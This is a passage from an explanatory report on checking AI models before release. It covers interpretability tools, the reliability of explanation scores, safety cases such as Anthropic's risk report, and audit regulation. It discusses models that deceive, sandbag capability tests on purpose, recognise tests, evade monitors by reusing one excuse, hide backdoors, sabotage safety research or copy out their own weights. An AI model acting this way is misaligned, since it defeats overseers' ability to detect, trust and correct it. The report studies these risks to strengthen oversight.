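Auditors also have to choose which tokens to read. In the same study, descriptions from the start of the model's answer mentioned the secret word far more often than descriptions from anywhere else. Averaging activations over many tokens, which reduces the compute needed to cover long transcripts, made the word harder to find. In the clerical tasks, averaging helped find the invented results until the window became longer than the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know what the problem is can't know which setting to use.

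Results from activation oracles also depend on how the auditor words the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests an answer, so an auditor could get a different result by asking a more leading question. Asking several versions and reporting all the answers would at least reveal any sensitivity to wording.

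### Scores for automated explanations

An SAE can have many thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model explain each feature and another score the explanation. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores depend on the features or on how researchers run this process. They used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = *σ*²(between) / (*σ*²(between) + *σ*²(within)),

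where *σ*²(between) is the variance between different features and *σ*²(within) is the variance in the same feature's score when the procedure changes. If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance within them is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, which means that three quarters of the variation comes from the procedure. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor.

The reported values below are for the open model Apertus-8B and cover two kinds of score. In detection, the scoring model uses the explanation to pick out texts that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is at each token.

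| What the researchers changed | ICC, detection | ICC, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanations | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanations | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed its scores, but choosing different examples at random changed them almost completely. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. For all four kinds of score tested, on both models, procedural choices accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's design did.

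Changing the collection of texts is a less clear-cut case, since a feature for legal language may really be easier to explain with legal texts. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this reason doesn't apply.

Averages hide the problem because mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. Yet on most kinds of score, the ten best features from one random set of examples overlapped with the ten best from another no more than expected by chance. Someone comparing whole SAEs might never notice this, but an auditor who reads only the features with the best explanations would be reading a largely random selection.

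van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new random examples and relying on it only if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. They also want researchers to report the texts, the number of draws and the explaining model. These measures would expose unstable scores, but the study did not test whether they lead to better conclusions.

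A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had learned nothing, but in many settings their features got explanation scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

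This is likely because a random network still passes on patterns in its input. A feature that responds to the word "the" is easy to explain but doesn't show what the model learned in training. Consistent with this, features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to more varied text. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

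Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model, which any auditor with the weights could do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of SAE features that reappear across seeds passes this test. The share collapsed in SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 but stayed large in those trained on the real GPT-2. Checking whether a feature reappears takes more compute because it requires training several SAEs, but it can rule out some features that auditors would accept based on a convincing explanation.

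### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, a small set of components that can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied toy networks small enough to examine every candidate circuit, and found several that reproduced the same behaviour with no errors. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation.

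Two different interpretations can fit the same network's behavior. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. It might compute "A or B" and subtract "A and B", or it might compute "A without B" and add "B without A". Both methods give the right output for all four combinations of inputs.

Researchers can try to choose between such methods by copying internal values from one input's computation into another's and checking whether the output changes as each method predicts. In the networks Méloux and colleagues studied, several methods passed this test perfectly, and the same method could match several different parts of a network.

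Having more than one explanation for a model's behaviour matters for a release if the explanations predict different behaviour on untested inputs. A developer who disables one circuit to remove a bad behaviour might leave another that can still produce it.

Larger networks may have more or fewer alternative circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for them in pre-trained language models from three families. For each question, the researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that a circuit study would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is somewhat reassuring for behaviour that a model shows consistently, although alternatives could also exist outside the groups the researchers searched.

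The way researchers disable a neuron can also matter. In one part of that study, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions than replacing their values with values from other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports more generally that evidence from circuits doesn't hold when the analysis is changed in equally reasonable ways. The circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable, so a developer who presents one as evidence can't assume the others would support the same conclusion.

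### Cross-checks and choices fixed in advance

Steering is the best-tested way to check a particular description. When an edited description changes the model's behaviour as expected, as the change from "reward" to "penalty" did, the original probably captured something the model was using. A failure, as in about half of the poetry trials, is harder to interpret, because the description may be wrong or the researchers may have steered at the wrong layer. Even a success doesn't establish that the explanation is complete, since several explanations can pass the same causal test.

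Agreement between tools is useful when the tools can fail in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active SAE features generally supported the claims in NLA descriptions. But SAE features often stand for broader concepts than the claims do, so a feature for Korean history would support a description even if it named the wrong king. Both tools also read the same activations, so neither can detect information missing from them. The attribution graph for the answer 491 was a stronger check because it traced how information from different parts of the conversation contributed to the output.

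An auditor who tries many settings also needs protection against chance findings. Five layers, four wordings of a question and three versions of a tool give 60 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. Real results would be correlated, so the figure would be lower, but an auditor could still report a striking result and omit the rest.

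Choosing a single setting in advance prevents this, but the setting may be a bad one. In the audit of the reward-pleasing model, an auditor who had committed to the later layer would have missed the central idea. It would be safer to fix a list of settings beforehand and report the results for all of them, including null results. Anthropic did part of this in that audit by freezing its adjusted grading rule before the main runs. None of these studies compared audits with and without settings fixed in advance, so the benefit for release checks is untested.

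## What would count as a sufficient check

In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda argued that inspection is better at showing that a model has a problem than at showing that it has none. If an auditor finds signs that a model is deceiving its users, others can follow them up, for instance by steering the model or building a scenario in which it should misbehave. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be honest, or the tools may have missed the deception. Nanda once believed that interpretability could make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable, but by 2025 he doubted that any current line of research would do so for systems far more capable than people.

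Nanda's main reason is that nobody knows how much of a model an auditor has to understand before a failure to find deception is good evidence that there is none. It could be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. Models seem to combine some tidy, interpretable structure with many special-case rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that an important ability such as deception would be in the tidy part, but he can't be sure. In principle, a developer could avoid the question by releasing only the part of the model it understands, which would remove any flaw hidden in the rest, but current explanations are much too incomplete for that.

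Nanda still thinks inspection is worth doing, because its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. A model may pass a behavioural test because it recognises the test. A probe can also fail, but often for some other reason, so it can add information even if it is less accurate. Nanda suggests starting with probes that need little compute and, when one flags something, running slower checks, such as having another model read the written reasoning. He also suggests using inspection to find out whether a model passed a test only because it knew it was being tested.

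### The value of a clean result

The effect of a clean result depends on three numbers. Let *π* be the share of models that have a hidden flaw, *d* the share of flawed models that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound models that set off a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

*π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 5% of models have a hidden flaw, the check catches half of them, and 5% of sound models raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 25 of those pass. Of the 950 sound models, about 902 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 25 in 927 chance of being flawed, or about 2.7%. The check has roughly halved the risk. Other detection rates give very different results:

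| Share of flawed models caught | Flawed models that pass, out of 50 | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 1 | 0.1% |

Nanda tentatively defines "high reliability" as about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. With these invented figures, a check would have to catch 98% of flawed models for a clean result to leave only a 0.1% chance of a flaw.

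An alarm is not conclusive either. With a detection rate of 50%, the check flags 25 flawed models and about 47 sound ones, so only about a third of its alarms are right. But unlike a clean result, an alarm gives the auditor a specific flaw to test for. The auditor can run that test directly and discard the alarm if it finds nothing.

Nobody can fill in this table for a real release, because the detection rate is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need a set of flawed models that included the ones their tools had missed. They have such sets only for flaws they planted, and success rates on those vary widely with the planting method. For strategic deception, they don't even have cases they can label with confidence. A model's training can also make internal readings less trustworthy, so a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. The share of flawed models is just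 as uncertain. If it were 20% instead of 5%, a clean result from the check that catches half would still leave about a 12% chance that the model is flawed.

### Two checks that miss the same flaws

Nanda's argument for a second kind of check depends on the two kinds failing on different models. Suppose a behavioural test and an inspection each catch half of the flawed models, and each raises false alarms on a separate, random 5% of the sound ones:

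| How the inspection's misses relate to the test's | Flawed models that pass both, out of 50 | Chance of a flaw after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| It misses exactly the same models | 25 | 2.8% |
| It catches a fifth of the models that the test missed | 20 | 2.3% |
| Its misses are independent of the test's | 12.5 | 1.4% |
| It catches every model that the test missed | 0 | 0% |

If the inspection misses the same flawed models as the behavioural tests, it only adds false alarms. A model that passes both is then slightly more likely to be flawed than one that passed the behavioural tests and was not inspected, because the inspection has removed some sound models and no flawed ones. A developer therefore needs to know how often the inspection detects flaws that behavioural tests have missed, and its overall detection rate may be a poor guide to that.

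The two kinds of check probably share some blind spots, because both depend on the texts that somebody runs through the model, and the same people often choose them. For example, neither kind could have shown what Mythos 5 would do in the hacking incidents, because Anthropic had not tested it in a comparable scenario. Using inspection on transcripts that behavioural monitoring has already flagged reveals little about what inspection would catch alone.

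The overlap could be smaller for a flaw that the usual prompts activate but that never shows in the answers, such as an unspoken suspicion of being tested. Inspection is most useful for such flaws, but auditors also find these readings the hardest to confirm. A company may be reluctant to delay a product because of evidence that nobody can reproduce in the model's behaviour.

### A safety case

In a safety case, the developer breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reader can see how much depends on any one of them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes this kind of argument about two models, Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one called Model 2, which the company uses only internally. The argument covers eight ways a misaligned model might help cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in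 code to benefit later models, and copying its own weights to outside computers.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. Such understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The definition is sensible because a model can scheme while its output looks harmless. But it also means that Anthropic is arguing that something is absent when nobody can yet measure it directly.

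The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Anthropic counts a form of misalignment as known if it has reason to think that it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors, and the total is their sum:

risk = Σ (probability that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm not prevented).

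*making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a blog post that goes through the argument claim by claim, matches the claims to the factors as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not stated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
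| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low for probability and harm combined (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

The alignment assessment, which includes the behavioural audit and the inspection work, directly supports one part of Claim 3. This is Claim 3.4, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the assessment's results. The other three supports for Claim 3 are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and an examination of how it trained these two models. The argument would have the same structure if the assessment had included no inspection.

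Inspection may matter more to Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to undermine its oversight on purpose, for example by planning something without leaving signs that its monitors would pick up. Claim 1 isn't in the table, but much of the table depends on it, because Anthropic often reasons that it would have seen a problem if there were one. In the invented example above, a clean result lowers a 5% risk to 0.6% if the assessment would catch 90% of severely misaligned models, but only to 4.7% if those models can hide and the assessment would catch 10%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

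Mowshowitz, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence for it, which is that the models do badly when tested on whether they can reason without writing it down, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and misbehave selectively. A model that recognised these tests could do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance on this point in the natural language autoencoder (NLA) evidence. That reassurance should be modest, since NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 sometimes gave no sign that the model was aware of a test even when it had just written that it was in one.

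Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave inspection a similar supporting role in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It listed "exploratory" interpretability work as support for the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment, alongside evidence about the model's reliability, awareness of tests and ability to carry out sabotage.

The August report's section on the argument's limits includes four possibilities that could make a clean result misleading. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Awareness of being tested might be more common than it appears, and some context-dependent misalignment might be both harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic's claims imply that the risk is very low, but it partly allows for these possibilities by rating the risk as low instead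 of very low, because it is unsure of the argument.

Contamination is a further problem, because a model that saw its tests during training may have learned to do well on those tests in particular. Anthropic considers this unlikely to have affected the assessment much. It also had Mythos 5 review a draft of its risk assessment, with access to internal documents, messages and code, and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and pointed out that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. An outside auditor would have had trouble discovering the leak. However, a review by one of the models under assessment is an odd safeguard, because it would be least trustworthy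 if Claim 1 were false.

Repeated uses of one monitor can share a blind spot, just as two different checks can. This weakens another part of Anthropic's argument, that a model would usually have to make many harmful attempts to cause a catastrophe and that the company's monitors would catch at least one. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each of 20 attempts, and the chances are independent, it will catch at least one about 88% of the time. But if it misses the first attempt because of an excuse the model gives, the same excuse will probably work the other 19 times. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice real hacking in its own evaluations until it searched old transcripts.

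A safety case makes these weaknesses much easier to find than a long list of test results does, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence has to be. Two careful readers can accept all the evidence in the report and still disagree about whether "somewhat unlikely" is good enough.

### Proofs about a model's behaviour

A proof could rule out a failure in a way that no number of clean tests can. Gross and colleagues tried to derive such proofs from interpretability in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their method starts with a model's weights *θ*, a distribution of inputs *D*, and an explanation *E* of how the model works. A program called a verifier, *V*, uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a level that the model's accuracy can't fall below:

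accuracy of the model on *D* ≥ *V*(*θ*, *E*).

The verifier doesn't have to trust the explanation. A poor explanation still gives a true guarantee, but it may be a useless one, such as "at least 0%". A good explanation gives a higher guarantee from a shorter calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, therefore treats the method as a way of grading explanations. This is a stricter test than an NLA's reconstruction score, which can be high even when most of the description is false.

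Gross and colleagues used small models trained to output the largest number in a list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can run the model on every one and prove its exact accuracy, even if nobody understands how the model works. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ lists, which is too many for this to be practical.

An explanation of how a model works can reduce the calculations needed to verify its behavior. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number in a list and copies it to the output. In a simplified version of the proof, the verifier would check that each number gets more attention than every smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 possible numbers. It would then check that attending to a number gives that number the highest output score. These checks would cover every possible list with a few thousand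 calculations.

Real models don't follow such an explanation exactly, so a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the right answer leads by 5 points, and each component of the model adds an unexplained error of up to 1 point in either direction. With three components, the right answer must still lead by at least 2. With ten, the errors could add up to 10 points and the proof fails, even though random errors of that size would usually total about 3 points and leave the answer unchanged. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of these structureless errors as a key obstacle. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which might work on larger models but would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

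Their models had a single layer with only attention heads. They lacked the blocks that process each position separately and the steps that rescale vectors between layers, both of which are standard in large language models. Even in these models, the researchers could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about what an attention head copies. *Evaluating Explanations* lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work that used the method. Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned a problem from group theory, so these networks were still very far from a model that a company would release.

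Defining what to prove may be harder than coping with a model's size. A proof needs an exact statement, such as "outputs the largest number". Nobody has written a comparable definition of "does not deceive its users", and researchers can't yet agree on which individual answers count as deceptive. Until someone writes that definition, better methods of finding proofs won't help to prove that a model meets it.

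The guarantee also applies only to the distribution *D* and only on average. A model proven right on at least 99.9% of inputs could still fail on one in a thousand, and a backdoor could affect far fewer than that. Before a release, a developer would want a guarantee that covers the worst inputs, including ones an attacker chooses. Proofs may become useful sooner for narrow, precisely defined properties, but an auditor would still need other evidence about honesty or intent.

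### A fixed procedure with known error rates

Doctors can use a test without understanding everything about a disease if someone has measured how often the test is wrong. A release audit could work the same way. Auditors would write down the prompts, tools, layers, number of runs, auditing model and the result that counts as an alarm. They would run the procedure, unchanged, on models with known flaws and on sound ones, and publish both error rates. They would then run it on the model awaiting release, and the developer could use the measured error rates in the calculation above.

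Showing that a check is sufficient would take far more test models than most studies have used. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure catches at least 90% of flawed models, an auditor needs to test it on 29 independent flawed models, and it must catch all of them. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of catching all *n* models would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. If the procedure misses one, the auditor needs 46 models. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 sound models with no false alarms.

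The largest blind audit had enough flawed models, but they shared only 14 behaviours, and the audit included no sound models. The sandbagging game and Anthropic's test with saboteurs did include sound models, but each had only five models in total. None of these studies aimed to certify a procedure, and their limits mean that nobody yet has the error rates a release standard would need.

Auditors would also have to keep many of the test models secret from the people who build the tools. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's list of eight threats, that showing a company has dealt with dangers it thought of in advance is weak evidence about a danger it did not think of. If the tool builders had never seen some of the planted flaws, an auditor could measure how well the procedure handles surprises, although only those that some researcher had imagined.

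A developer also needs to decide in advance what it will do after an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a developer that releases ten sound models a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each year. It will be tempted to explain alarms away, and after a few false ones it may dismiss a real one. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a company's written threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even then. A less burdensome rule might be to require a particular follow-up test after any alarm and to hold the release until the model passes it.

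Developers don't yet use a common procedure that auditors could measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, divides the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Inspection is not one of these three categories, although an adversarial auditor could use it. Anthropic's assessments include inspection, but the company has changed its tools and measures from one model to the next. Such changes are reasonable while the tools are improving quickly, but an error rate measured in spring may not apply to an audit in autumn.

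A fixed procedure seems the most practical of the three standards to work towards, because even a partial version would be useful. A developer could report that its audit had found all 29 planted saboteurs and raised no alarm on 59 sound models. For at least one kind of flaw, the safety case would then contain a measurement instead of a phrase such as "we would probably have noticed", though the result would not show that a new model was safe.

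### What the rules require

As far as is publicly known, none of the main rules for frontier developers requires them to inspect a model's activations or weights, and none defines a passing result. The rules mostly require developers to have a safety process, describe it and follow it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers testing methods in the most detail. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks promise to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. The code's examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, which are models with planted behaviours. Inspection could be part of these evaluations, and might become expected if it proved reliable. But each company defines its own risk levels and its own criteria for acceptable risk.

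California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Incident reports could eventually help measure how many flaws release audits miss, which is the figure auditors most lack.

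Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit of a company differs from a check on each model, since a company may release several models between audits.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may bring in outside auditors sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

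Two reviews of Anthropic's August report illustrate how heavily an auditor's findings depend on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part that draws on the alignment assessment. They work at METR, the organisation investigating the hacking incidents. They had only the internal version of the report to work from, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

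The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that material was missing and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with good access could therefore challenge the company on a specific judgement while accepting its overall rating.

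Neither review amounts to an independent inspection of the models' activations. The accord's standards or the Illinois audits could provide for one, but a company could also commit itself to one. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. A developer that wrote a fixed inspection procedure into its framework would therefore be legally required to carry it out. The developer could still change the procedure, but it would have to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.
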